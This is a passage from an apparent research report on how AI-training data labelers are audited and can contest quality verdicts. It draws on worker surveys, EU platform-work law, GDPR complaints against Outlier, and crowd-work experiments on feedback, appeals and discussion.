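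None of this corrects the auditor unless someone tells them the result. At one transcription service, transcribers can dispute a review through a form called *Transcriber Escalation Report*, and the operations team investigates and gives its findings to the reviewer. In Zendesk's software for checking customer service calls and chats, an employee can send a dispute to the original reviewer or to someone else. They must include a comment and can add the scores they think they deserved. Choosing the recipient is useful when a labeler suspects that the auditor has misread the guidelines, but it also lets people choose someone lenient.

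### What workers say about being graded

There is little systematic evidence on how preference labelers experience judgments about the quality of their work. The closest U.S. survey is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The report combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews. In the survey, 87% said they regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for. Among those who work to an estimated time per task, more than half said the estimate is often too short to do the task accurately.

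These complaints suggest that short time limits cause some bad labels, which appeals wouldn't fix. A labeler who has four minutes for the Python pair may not run the code. If an auditor with more time runs it and marks the label wrong, the verdict is correct, and an adjudicator should uphold it. The labeler could still fairly object to the time limit, but a vendor that only accepted objections to individual verdicts would miss that more useful complaint.

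The survey also suggests why workers might let a wrong verdict stand. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, so a labeler who spends 20 unpaid minutes writing a dispute gives up $5 of working time to recover perhaps $1.25 for a five-minute comparison. Disputing makes more sense if a rating or an account is at stake, or if there is no work to do anyway. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when none were available. Even so, a low number of disputes on a project would be weak evidence that its auditors are accurate.

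Workers managed through apps describe higher stakes. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one respondent in seven, said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. More may have been deactivated by mistake, because some workers may not have contested the decision and others may have lacked the evidence to overturn it. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Labelers risk much less by choosing the answer they think an auditor wants, so some of them probably do.

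A British project comes closest to comparing workplaces with and without a way to challenge scores. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-center workers and interviews with union representatives at eight centers. Just over 81% of workers in telecoms and finance said their employer records their calls constantly, typically with software that tries to detect the speakers' emotions. The representatives said call scores can affect up to 40% of variable pay. Some workers' scores had fallen without explanation, and representatives suspected that the software might penalize certain accents or neurodivergent people.

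At some call centers, workers can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while at others this is difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that workers' feelings toward the software appeared less negative where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. Eight centers are too few to separate the effect of these reviews from other possible differences, such as better managers or a stronger union. The interviews also covered how workers feel, and workers could welcome a review process that doesn't make the scores more accurate. Many managers had a limited understanding of the software, so they might have struggled to correct its mistakes.

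### What complaints can reveal about the data

The 87% figure is a poor estimate for data workers in general, because people with grievances have more reason to answer a voluntary survey about their working conditions. But a few reliable witnesses are enough to support some claims. If three labelers on the same project, who have never spoken to each other, all report that the same auditor rejects correct code for lacking comments, the vendor has good reason to check that auditor's verdicts.

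Workers' testimony can't establish that their labels were right, because a labeler who has misread the guidelines will feel just as wronged as one whose auditor has misread them. Confidentiality agreements make it harder to tell who is right, since an outsider can't judge a label if the worker can't show them the prompt and the two answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be able to organize without fear of violating these agreements.

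Complaints are also one-sided, because workers have every reason to report good work that an auditor rejected and almost none to report bad work that an auditor passed. A vendor that studied only disputes would conclude that its auditors are too strict, even if they were mostly too lenient. The surveys aren't enough to tell which is true. The vendor would have to mix disputed labels with a random sample of undisputed ones, hide the auditors' verdicts, and have other people judge them all.

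### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would require platforms to do some of what they now do voluntarily. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it gives workers the right to get information about the automated systems that manage them, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Simet and Bacciarelli add that platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate their performance, and that only a human may decide to suspend or fire someone.

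A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to pass them. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions have warned that some governments plan to weaken existing labor law. For now, a labeler's rights under the directive depend heavily on which country they work in.

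Labelers who work in the EU through an online platform are probably covered, because the directive concerns work that people find through digital platforms, and data annotation fits that description. It is less clear how much of the grading process the directive covers. It seems a labeler could ask a human to review an automatic ban, such as the one Toloka's customers can set to follow five rejections in ten tasks. A single rejection by another contributor may not qualify, because it is a minor decision that a human has already made. By challenging the ban, though, a labeler might get someone to look at the five rejections behind it. Even then, the law would protect only the labeler's access to work, and the vendor could still leave the labels out of the dataset.

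Outlier's rules allow automated decisions of the kind the directive addresses. Its August 2026 screen-monitoring notice, as described in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), allows it to capture a contributor's screen about once a minute on some projects. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. The captures could help a labeler prove that they had run the code before choosing an answer, but only if the labeler asked before the captures were deleted and Scale AI agreed to look.

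noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, also filed five complaints about Outlier on October 27, 2026 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It filed them in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria on behalf of individual workers, according to its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints allege that Outlier lets advertising and analytics companies track people while they work, makes workers repeat face and identity checks, and ignored requests for copies of their data. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) lists these three grievances and none about quality verdicts.

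According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints allege that Outlier repeated identity checks without explanation, and noyb has asked regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks. Four contributors also say they asked for their personal data and got no answer. This claim may matter most for contesting quality judgments. If a labeler's records include past ratings and the reasons for them, the labeler could use a copy to begin a challenge.

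Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in an October 28 statement to Reuters, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. Popular AI points out that Scale AI's own notice gives the company's "legitimate interests", not consent, as the basis for screen monitoring. Contributors may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. Regulators had not ruled on any of the complaints by early November.

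## Experiments on feedback, rejection and appeal in paid crowd work

The best way to test whether appeals improve a vendor's data would be to let some labelers contest judgments of their work, withhold that option from others, and compare the labels. The closest experiments come from crowd work, the small paid tasks that people do on sites such as Mechanical Turk. Many of these tasks, such as identifying a flower, have a right answer. That makes accuracy easy to measure, but the results may not apply to preference labeling.

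### A panel of other workers

On Mechanical Turk, customers seldom answer complaints about rejections, since reading one can cost more than the disputed payment. In *Turkish Judge*, Cohen, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2020) built a site where other workers decide instead. A rejected worker explains why the work was good. Three to five other workers see the task, the explanation and the customer's reason for the rejection, then vote to uphold or overturn it. The customer then gets a file of the results and can reverse the rejections judged unfair by uploading it to Mechanical Turk.

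Cohen and colleagues tested this on 98 simulated appeals from a simple text classification task, with five workers deciding each one. They counted a rejection as mistaken if at least 75% of the rejected worker's answers were right. The panels overturned 27 of 50 mistaken rejections and 2 of 48 correct ones. The table breaks the results down by the accuracy of the work, using counts calculated from the published percentages and totals.

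| Share of answers right | Simulated appeals | Rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| 67% | 8 | 1 (12.5%) |
| 83% | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| 100% | 24 | 19 (79%) |

The researchers had worried that workers would side with each other against customers, but the panels were stricter than expected. Of the 23 mistaken rejections that the panels let stand, 18 involved work with 83% of the answers right. These count as mistaken because the researchers chose a passing mark of 75%, which they call generous, but a judge who spots a wrong answer may reasonably think the customer had grounds to reject the work. The panels restored 19 of the 24 perfect submissions and 10 of the 74 flawed ones, so they seem to have recognized good work fairly well and disagreed with the researchers about the passing mark.

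The judges also read the customer's reason before voting, which may have drawn their attention to the faults. A vendor could tell its panel what counts as a pass and show the auditor's reason only after each judge has formed a first opinion.

These results also show that an overturn rate can be far from the true rate of mistakes. The panels overturned 30% of the rejections, although 51% were wrong by the researchers' standard.

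### Who would appeal

Simulated appeals can't show who would file a real one, which could determine whether a panel helps. Some projects reject a great deal of work. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers manually reviewed 2,363 submissions from Mechanical Turk workers and rejected 1,163 (49.2%), even though every worker had an approval rate of at least 97%. Common reasons were copied text and the lack of a meaningful explanation, so a rejection didn't always mean the label was wrong.

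Suppose 5% of those 1,163 rejections were mistakes. If every rejected worker appealed, panels with the same error rates as those in *Turkish Judge* would restore about 31 good submissions and 46 bad ones. If all the wrongly rejected workers appealed but only a tenth of the others did, the panels would still restore about 31 good submissions but only about five bad ones. These figures are uncertain because 2 mistakes in 48 cases is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

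In a simulated organization, Olson-Buchanan (1997, *To Grieve or Not to Grieve*) found that people who valued their pay and were satisfied with their own performance were likely to file a grievance against their manager, while people who liked the job and thought the evaluations were fair were not. A labeling project might therefore get complaints mostly from confident people, whether or not they are right.

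Fear of retaliation could keep other workers from appealing. Olson (1992), in *Voicing discontent*, cites earlier research suggesting that managers punish people who file grievances by giving them lower ratings and fewer chances of promotion. Workers in a simulation don't have this worry because nobody will grade their next task. Hiding names might reduce the risk. *Crowd Guilds* describes a two-week field experiment with double-blind peer assessment, in which workers and assessors don't know each other's identities, but the assessors were certifying workers rather than hearing appeals.

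A panel would also have to handle preferences differently from text classification. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer 1, and a careful labeler prefers answer 2. If five judges each vote for the answer they like better, the labeler will lose the appeal 84% of the time despite doing nothing wrong. It would be better to ask the judges whether the labeler followed the guidelines, because they could say yes even if they preferred the other answer.

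### What feedback does without a right to reply

Workers seem to label more accurately when they know someone will look at their work, even if they get no feedback. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), paid workers marked points in images, and those in a "shredded" condition, who expected the researchers to throw their labels away, were 7.2% less accurate. The paper attributes this to people having no incentive to be careful when nobody will check. But doing work that will be thrown away is also discouraging, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

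Showing workers a score helps less than one might hope. *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation* (Hijikata and Ishizaki, 2025) tested this with 645 workers on CrowdWorks, a Japanese platform. The workers decided which of two similar wildflowers appeared in each of 20 photographs, with a guide to telling them apart always on the screen. They could then stop or do another 20. Each round paid 50 yen.

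One group was told nothing about its results, a second saw the percentage it had got right in the first round, and a third saw the percentage and could also earn a 25-yen bonus for scoring well. Hijikata and Ishizaki called workers high-quality if they got at least 80% right in the first round, a threshold they set after testing the task on 13 students.

Feedback alone did not improve accuracy. Average scores rose from 76% in the first round to 83% in the second. They rose in every group, including the one that saw no score, and the increase didn't differ significantly between groups. High-quality workers averaged about 86% in both rounds. Low-quality workers improved with or without feedback, probably through practice and because some of them had been unlucky in the first round.

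Low-quality workers who were eligible for the bonus scored higher on average in the second round than those in the other groups, but this may be mostly because weaker workers left. Fewer of those eligible for the bonus chose to continue, and individual workers did not improve significantly more than those in the other groups.

Hijikata and Ishizaki also report that feedback kept high-quality workers on the task longer, the finding most relevant to who stays in a labeling workforce. The evidence is modest. Their test compares each group's rate of continuing with the rate expected if all three groups behaved alike, and the clearest difference is the bonus group's low rate. The group that saw only its score continued somewhat more often than expected, but the test doesn't compare it directly with the group that saw nothing. Across workers of all abilities, feedback made no difference to how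 many continued.

The feedback in this experiment was also unusually sparse and reliable. A worker who saw "70%" knew that six answers were wrong but not which six, so they had nothing specific to learn from or object to. The percentage was correct because the researchers knew which flower was in each photograph. Preference labelers get verdicts that may be wrong, and the experiment can't show how people respond to those.

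More detailed feedback worked better in an earlier experiment. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to write reviews of six products they owned. One group received no feedback. A second checked each of its reviews against a list of ten features of good reviews, such as comparing the product with others. A third received an expert's assessment based on the same list, with written comments, while working on the next review. The expert rated all the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group had written them.

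| Group | Workers analyzed | Dropout rate | Average rating | Change in rating per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49 | 47% | 5.69 | −0.03 |
| Self-assessment | 20 | 78% | 6.35 | +0.25 |
| Outside feedback | 36 | 61% | 6.01 | +0.10 |

Both kinds of feedback were associated with better reviews, and the difference between them was not significant. This is encouraging for a vendor, because labelers can use a checklist without an auditor. A labeler judging the Python pair could answer "Did you run both functions?" before submitting, and correct an oversight before there is a quality judgment to contest.

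The dropout rates make the result harder to interpret. As Dow and colleagues point out, poor writers may have left once they realized the task involved assessment, which would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. The self-assessment group improved steadily from one review to the next, which looks like learning, but only 20 people remained in it.

The experiment's measure of quality is also a problem, because the expert whose ratings are in the table wrote the outside feedback. The writers in that group may partly have learned what this one person liked. Other Mechanical Turk workers rated the same reviews, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A professional copy editor agreed with the expert only moderately (kappa 0.41). Labelers who learned an auditor's mistaken rule would appear to improve in the same way.

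Dow and colleagues also asked the self-assessment group to rate their own reviews. The workers' ratings averaged 7.9 and the expert's ratings of the same reviews averaged 6.1, and the two were only weakly related. If labelers are similar, their confidence would help very little to identify which appeals deserve to succeed.

Writers who received outside feedback revised their reviews more than twice as often as those who assessed themselves (56.5% against 24.8%). The revised reviews received slightly higher independent ratings than the originals (5.87 against 5.58). Writers had no way to tell the expert that a comment was mistaken. This hardly matters for a product review, because the writer can ignore bad advice and still get paid, but a preference labeler who ignores a wrong verdict may get more wrong verdicts.

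### Making graders live with their verdicts

Appeals are one way to make auditors more careful, and another is to make their mistakes inconvenient for them. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) takes the second approach in a rating system for a crowd-work platform. Customers who give a worker a high rating see more of that worker on their future tasks, so those who overrate a bad worker get that worker again. Workers who rate a customer highly see that customer's tasks at the top of their list.

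To test *Boomerang*, the researchers had 35 experienced customers rate workers and then privately choose the best of three workers, ten times. Ratings from the usual system predicted an average of 3.9 of the ten choices, only slightly more than the 3.3 expected from guessing. Ratings under *Boomerang* predicted 4.6. Customers using it gave the top rating to fewer than nine of 21 workers, compared with about 15 under the usual system. In a parallel test where 42 workers rated customers, *Boomerang* raised the average number of choices predicted from 4.5 to 5.6.

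A second experiment bears more directly on quality judgments. Gaikwad and colleagues asked 12 customers to accept or reject each of a set of titles that workers had written to summarize search queries. Two members of a separate rating team had already marked the titles as correct or incorrect, with a third settling disagreements. To test whether publicity would change the customers' verdicts, the researchers told some of them that workers would see how often they rejected people of similar standing. Those customers matched the team's marks 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others.

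The 66% figure is one of the few direct measurements of how accurately people grade crowd work. Experienced customers, working as they normally would, misjudged about one submission in three. The published results don't separate good work they rejected from bad work they accepted, and only wrongful rejections would lead to appeals. The sample was very small, at twelve people, and they weren't spending their own money or waiting for these workers to return. The difference between the groups is promising, but its size is uncertain.

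The threat to the customers was realistic. The researchers gave 40 workers a choice of tasks and randomly assigned each customer a rejection rate. Of the tasks the workers completed, 75% came from customers who supposedly rejected 3% of work or less. Workers mostly avoided the other customers, even though they couldn't tell whether those customers' rejections were justified. This supports AWS's warning that workers avoid customers who reject unfairly, but it also means a customer could lose workers by correctly rejecting bad work.

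A labeling vendor couldn't copy this exactly, since labelers seldom choose their auditors. But it could track how often adjudicators overturn each auditor's verdicts and use that rate when assigning reviews. This would give auditors a reason to be accurate, as long as someone else decides the appeals. Otherwise, auditors could keep their rate low by rejecting every appeal.

Rejection itself can improve work, at least in theory, and an appeal system that weakened it could do harm. Hu and Zhao, in *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms*, model a task as a contest. Workers choose how good to make their submissions, better work costs more effort, and the customer pays only for the best ones. Let $w$ be the payment, $\pi$ the share of submissions that the customer accepts, and $\bar{s}$ the ability of the most capable worker, measured as quality produced per unit of effort. Abilities are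 spread evenly between zero and $\bar{s}$. With a large number of workers, everyone good enough to be accepted submits work of quality

$$q^* = w\,\bar{s}\,(1-\pi)$$

and everyone else does nothing useful. To see why, take the weakest worker who still gets accepted. If the customer accepts the top 60%, this worker's ability is $0.4\,\bar{s}$. The worker will spend effort worth up to the full payment $w$, which buys quality of $0.4\,w\bar{s}$. More capable workers match that level at lower cost and have no reason to exceed it. If the customer accepts everything, $\pi$ equals 1 and quality falls to zero.

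Hu and Zhao conclude that rejection can benefit customers and platforms, and can even make workers as a group better off. Their comparison makes rejection look better for workers than it should, because in the model a customer who accepts everything also pays nothing. The paper recommends that platforms charge customers a fee for each rejection instead of setting a minimum acceptance rate. Without a fee, a customer could recruit a very large crowd, reject nearly all of their work, and leave the platform with the recruitment costs and angry workers. A fee discourages careless rejections without requiring an appeal, but it discourages justified ones equally.

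Appeals have no value in this model, because the customer ranks every submission without error. Suppose instead that the customer sets a fixed passing standard, wrongly rejects a share $a$ of good work and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of bad work. Careful workers get paid with probability $1-a$ and careless ones with probability $b$, so being careful raises expected pay by only $(1-a-b)\,w$. If both error rates are 10%, the financial incentive to be careful is 20% smaller than it would be without errors.

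An appeal system reduces $a$, the share of good work rejected, but can increase $b$, the share of bad work accepted. Suppose everyone appeals to a panel with the error rates from *Turkish Judge*. If auditors wrongly reject 10% of good work and accept 10% of bad work, the reward for care rises from 80% of the payment to about 82%. If they wrongly reject only 5% of good work, the reward falls from 85% to 84%, because appeals then increase $b$ by more than they reduce $a$. Both changes are small, and would be more favorable if people with bad work tended not to appeal. The calculations also assume that auditors don't become more careful when they expect appeals, but the *Boomerang* result gives some reason to doubt this.

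### What happens when people can answer

The experiments on letting workers contest judgments of their work mostly come from ordinary workplaces and measure how people feel. Taylor and colleagues (1995), in *Due Process in Performance Appraisal*, randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers either to their organization's existing appraisal system or to one based on due process. Due process here usually means telling people the standards in advance, hearing their side and basing the judgment on evidence.

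Employees under the new system received lower ratings, yet they considered the system fairer and the appraisals more accurate. They also thought better of their managers and were more inclined to stay. The managers were more satisfied too, and reported less distortion of appraisals to serve their own interests.

The reported outcomes don't include whether anyone did better work. Employees may have been right that the appraisals were more accurate, and the lower ratings would fit with that if managers had previously been too generous, as customers were before *Boomerang*. But their belief is evidence about trust, and a vendor would still have to check the appraisals against the work. Because due process combines several elements, the experiment also can't show how much of the reaction came from being heard and how much from knowing the standards beforehand. *Procedural justice and performance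 appraisal* (1993) has the same limitation. In that field experiment, adding several elements of fair procedure to an appraisal system made employees more satisfied, but the researcher's model of why didn't fit the data.

*Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 students, separated having the opportunity to speak from actually speaking. Only the opportunity predicted how fair students thought the procedure was. An appeal process that hardly anyone uses might therefore make labelers feel fairly treated. That could be a good reason to have one, but it would change very few labels.

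Auditors' own experience of being graded may affect how they respond to such a system. Taylor, Masterson and colleagues (1998), in *Managers' reactions to procedurally just performance management systems*, found that managers welcomed fairer procedures more if they thought their own latest evaluation had been unfair. On platforms such as Outlier, where auditors are often contributors themselves, quite a few may think their own work has been graded unfairly.

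*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* describes an experiment that added conversation to paid data work and measured the effect on trained models. Crowd workers wrote examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, under three arrangements. In the first, they worked without expert help. In the second, linguists looked for weaknesses in the examples and repeatedly updated the rules for writing them. The third added a chatroom where workers and linguists could talk directly.

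The chatroom had no effect on the data. The linguists' involvement didn't make models more accurate on test sets from other sources, though it produced harder test examples and better results on some specialized tests. This is discouraging for two-way feedback but not decisive. The workers were discussing how to write examples and had no verdicts to contest. A labeler whose auditor has misread the guidelines has more to gain from talking. The linguists were also already revising the rules, which may have left little for a conversation to fix.

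### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have given a randomly chosen group of labelers a right to appeal and measured whether their labels, or a reward model trained on them, became more accurate. A vendor may have run such a trial privately. Each published experiment covers part of the question.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Could workers answer a verdict? | Effect on the work |
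|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Accuracy of the rejected work | Only in simulated appeals | Not measured |
| Hijikata and Ishizaki | Seeing a score, earning a bonus | No | No accuracy gain from the score |
| Dow and colleagues | Self-assessment, outside feedback | They could revise but not object | Higher expert ratings, possibly due to dropout |
| Gaikwad and colleagues | Consequences for the person grading | No | Not measured, but verdicts were more accurate |
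| Taylor and colleagues | A due-process appraisal system | Probably, as part of the package | None reported |
| *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* | Expert help, a chatroom | They could talk, but had no verdict to contest | None from the chatroom |

Experiments have measured accuracy when labelers argue with each other over answers, but persuading a peer is different from contesting a grade that affects one's pay.

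A direct trial would need at least four groups of labelers to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of being able to answer it. The first group would see only the verdicts on its work, the second would also get reasons, the third could reply to the auditor, and the fourth could appeal to an adjudicator. If the fourth group did better than the first but no better than the second, the vendor could give reasons without offering appeals.

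To measure success, people other than the auditors would have to recheck a random sample of labels from every group, without knowing which group a label came from or what the auditors had decided about it. The auditors' verdicts couldn't be the measure, for the same reason that the expert's ratings are a weak measure in the product review experiment. For factual questions, such as whether the Python function crashes, the people rechecking could establish the right answer. For preferences, a better test would be to train a reward model on each group's labels and see how well it predicts the choices of careful people who took no part in the trial.

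Researchers would need to recheck about 3,800 labels in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 12% to 10%. They would need more in practice, because one labeler's mistakes tend to resemble each other. A large project could manage this, but smaller ones might find it hard.

Keeping the groups apart would be harder. If one labeler's appeal reveals a gap in the guidelines and the vendor fixes it for everyone, the labels improve in all four groups and the comparison shows no benefit from appeals. Separate teams, each with its own auditors and its own copy of the guidelines, would avoid this. But the trial would need many teams per group, because with one or two, a single unusually good auditor could account for the whole difference.

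## Experiments in which labelers defend or reconsider their answers

In an appeal, one person gives reasons and another weighs them. Researchers have tested this exchange outside of actual appeals, with crowd workers and student annotators who had no rating or withheld pay to win back, though they sometimes earned a few cents for a right answer. Most of the tasks had known answers, so the results can show whether arguing makes labels more accurate or just makes people agree.

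### Asking for a reason

Having to give a reason seems to improve labels even if nobody reads the reason. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers gave only a rating, while others also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Individual ratings matched the official label 65% of the time without a quotation and 80% with one. The researchers had expected this because finding a plausible quotation for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. After practice, regular workers took about 29 seconds with the quotation and 27 without.

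Both tasks paid five cents, so part of the difference may come from people in a hurry avoiding the task that looked slower. Still, Nvidia's labelers already write a reason for every preference, and a vendor that does the same may get much of this benefit before it hears any appeals.

A labeler's reasons also help the people who review the label. When five workers rated a page independently, the majority was right 84% of the time without quotations and 92% with them. When four reviewers checked one worker's rating and quotation, the result was right 96% of the time. Kutlu and colleagues report that review corrected 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced none. These figures probably describe the four reviewers together, because they imply a final accuracy of 96%, while accuracy with one reviewer was only 85%. A single adjudicator might therefore do less well.

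Some corrections were easy. One worker marked a page as definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt, then quoted a passage about dogs that needed homes. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and changed the rating.

In an early trial, the workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official labels. The researchers never found out why, because the official labels came without reasons. Similarly, when an auditor rejects a label without explaining, an adjudicator doesn't know why the auditor and the labeler disagree. Figure Eight, a crowd-work company, encouraged customers to attach a reason to the answer for each gold question, and workers who disagreed could appeal.

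Some labels are easier to defend than others. A labeler can prove that a page is relevant by quoting one passage, but can't prove that it's irrelevant that way, because the rest of the page might be relevant. Similarly, a labeler who thinks an answer contains a false statement can quote it, but no single quotation proves that an answer is sound. An appeal system that requires evidence may favor labels based on a fault the labeler can quote.

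### Reading or hearing the other side

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, asked workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules were tricky. For example, a national official counted as having lived in the country, but working in a place didn't count as living there. The researchers chose sentences that earlier workers had found difficult.

Workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Other workers had to justify each answer, then read an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to change their own. Their accuracy was 66% before they read the opposing arguments and 71% after, so more than half the gain over the first group may have come from writing reasons.

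When more workers voted without arguments, accuracy leveled off at about 65%, because most people misread the same sentences in the same way. The full system reached 84% by combining arguments with a filter that kept workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. In a labeling project, that filter could exclude good labelers who write plainly or in a second language.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) let pairs of workers who disagreed argue in a live chat, where they could question each other and cite the task's rules by short names. The researchers compared this with having workers read a single written counterargument, as in Drapeau's experiment. They also tried the chat on only seven word puzzles, each with seven to ten possible answers.

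| Task and type of exchange | Workers | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Average time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, one written counterargument | 12 | 6.8 | 14 seconds |
| Sentences, live chat | 38 | 16.7 | 225 seconds |
| Word puzzles, live chat | 12 | 32.1 | 124 seconds |

The puzzle workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, a large gain that partly reflects the experiment's setup. Each worker had about six discussions, and some repeated arguments they had heard from an earlier partner, so one person's insight or mistake could spread through the whole group.

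Conversation seems to have helped because people could respond to a particular misunderstanding. When Chen and colleagues read the chats about the sentences, they attributed 79% of changed answers to a convincing argument and 18% to learning something about the rules. Workers who had argued did somewhat better on new sentences (74%, versus 67% for workers who hadn't), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On this evidence, a vendor can expect an argument to fix the disputed label but can't count on it to improve the labeler's later work.

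The researchers themselves doubt that having labelers argue is worthwhile for most training data, because buying more noisy labels may be cheaper. That reasoning holds when labelers make independent errors, but not when they share a misreading, as Drapeau's workers did.

### Do people follow the truth or the better talker?

The main objection to discussion is that it rewards persuasive people, or pulls everyone toward the majority or the boss. Even so, it can improve accuracy if the truth has enough of an advantage. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before the exchange, $u$ the chance that a wrong answer changes to a right one, and $d$ the chance that a right answer changes to a wrong one. The share that are right afterward is

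$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)\,u$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{u}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If 60% of answers start out right, reconsidering them raises accuracy only if wrong answers change at more than 1.5 times the rate of right ones. The ratio must exceed four if 80% start out right, and 19 if 95% do. Drapeau's workers started at about 60%, where discussion can help even if people are fairly easily persuaded to give up right answers.

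The same condition applies to appeals if $a$ is the share of contested verdicts that are correct. The panels in *Turkish Judge* overturned mistaken rejections about 13 times as often as correct ones, so they would fix more errors than they introduced as long as fewer than about 93% of the contested rejections were correct.

In an early version of their system, Drapeau and colleagues found that bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to give up right answers as good arguments persuaded to give up wrong ones. Later, they compared ordinary workers' arguments with more polished ones of their own. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading a researcher's, but the changes that followed a researcher's argument were no more likely to be correct. Accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% against 71%),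 though this difference could be due to chance.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) is the best test of conformity. The researchers put workers in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each case in writing, under pseudonyms, and then each member privately gave a final answer or called the case irresolvable. Workers became more accurate after discussing the cases that had known answers, which were sentences similar to Drapeau's. Smaller comparison groups, in which workers only looked again or also saw how others had voted, didn't improve significantly. Discussion therefore seems to have helped in a way that seeing the votes didn't.

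When a group split two to one, it settled on the majority's answer about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discourages groupthink, but the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the majority could still have won far more often than the lone dissenter. A better test would compare how often dissenters gave in when they were right and when they were wrong.

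One result goes against the objection, because groups were more likely to agree when one person did most of the writing and, on questions with known answers, more likely to agree on the right one. Perhaps the person who understood the rule explained it and the others had little to add. Groups whose members thought a case needed more expertise tended to settle on the wrong answer, so confident members may mislead a group most when nobody in it knows the subject.

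The workers in all of these experiments were strangers of equal standing. A labeler answering an auditor who will also grade next week's work has much more reason to give in than they did.

### Disagreements that talking can't settle

Schaekermann and colleagues also asked workers whether product reviews were sarcastic. Sarcasm has no official definition, so they expected these cases to be harder to resolve than the sentences, but they found no clear difference. The reasons for a group's disagreement mattered more. Groups were less likely to agree when members called a case subjective, blamed a vague definition or saw evidence pointing both ways. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of agreement were nearly 90% lower than if nobody did. However, workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed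 to agree.

This means that whoever reviews an appeal should ask what kind of disagreement it is before asking who is right. Suppose a user's flight leaves Tokyo at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday in January and takes ten hours, and the user asks when it lands in Los Angeles. Answer 1 shows neat working and gives 4 a.m. on Wednesday. Answer 2 gives only a time, 11 a.m. on Tuesday. The labeler prefers answer 2. The auditor reverses the label because a plane can't land before it takes off, overlooking that Los Angeles is 17 hours behind Tokyo and that answer 2 is therefore correct.

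The labeler appeals and explains that Los Angeles is 17 hours behind Tokyo in January. The plane lands at 4 a.m. on Wednesday Tokyo time, which is 11 a.m. on Tuesday in Los Angeles. Anyone can check this in a minute. If a panel voted on the two answers without reading the explanation, most members might make the auditor's mistake. The adjudicator should restore the label, and the vendor should look for other time-zone questions that the same auditor has reversed.

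Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. Answer 1 gives instructions for the most common kind of tap, while answer 2 asks which kind the user has. The labeler prefers answer 2 because the wrong instructions could waste an afternoon. The auditor prefers answer 1 because most users could start work immediately. The guidelines tell labelers to reward helpfulness and penalize guessing, so the labeler and the auditor can each cite a rule.

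More argument might produce agreement here, but only because someone got tired of arguing. The labeler broke no rule, so the adjudicator should withdraw the verdict against them and send the question to the system's designers. The designers might decide that an answer should cover the common case unless a wrong guess would be dangerous. The vendor can then apply the new rule to similar pairs, even if that means changing this labeler's choice.

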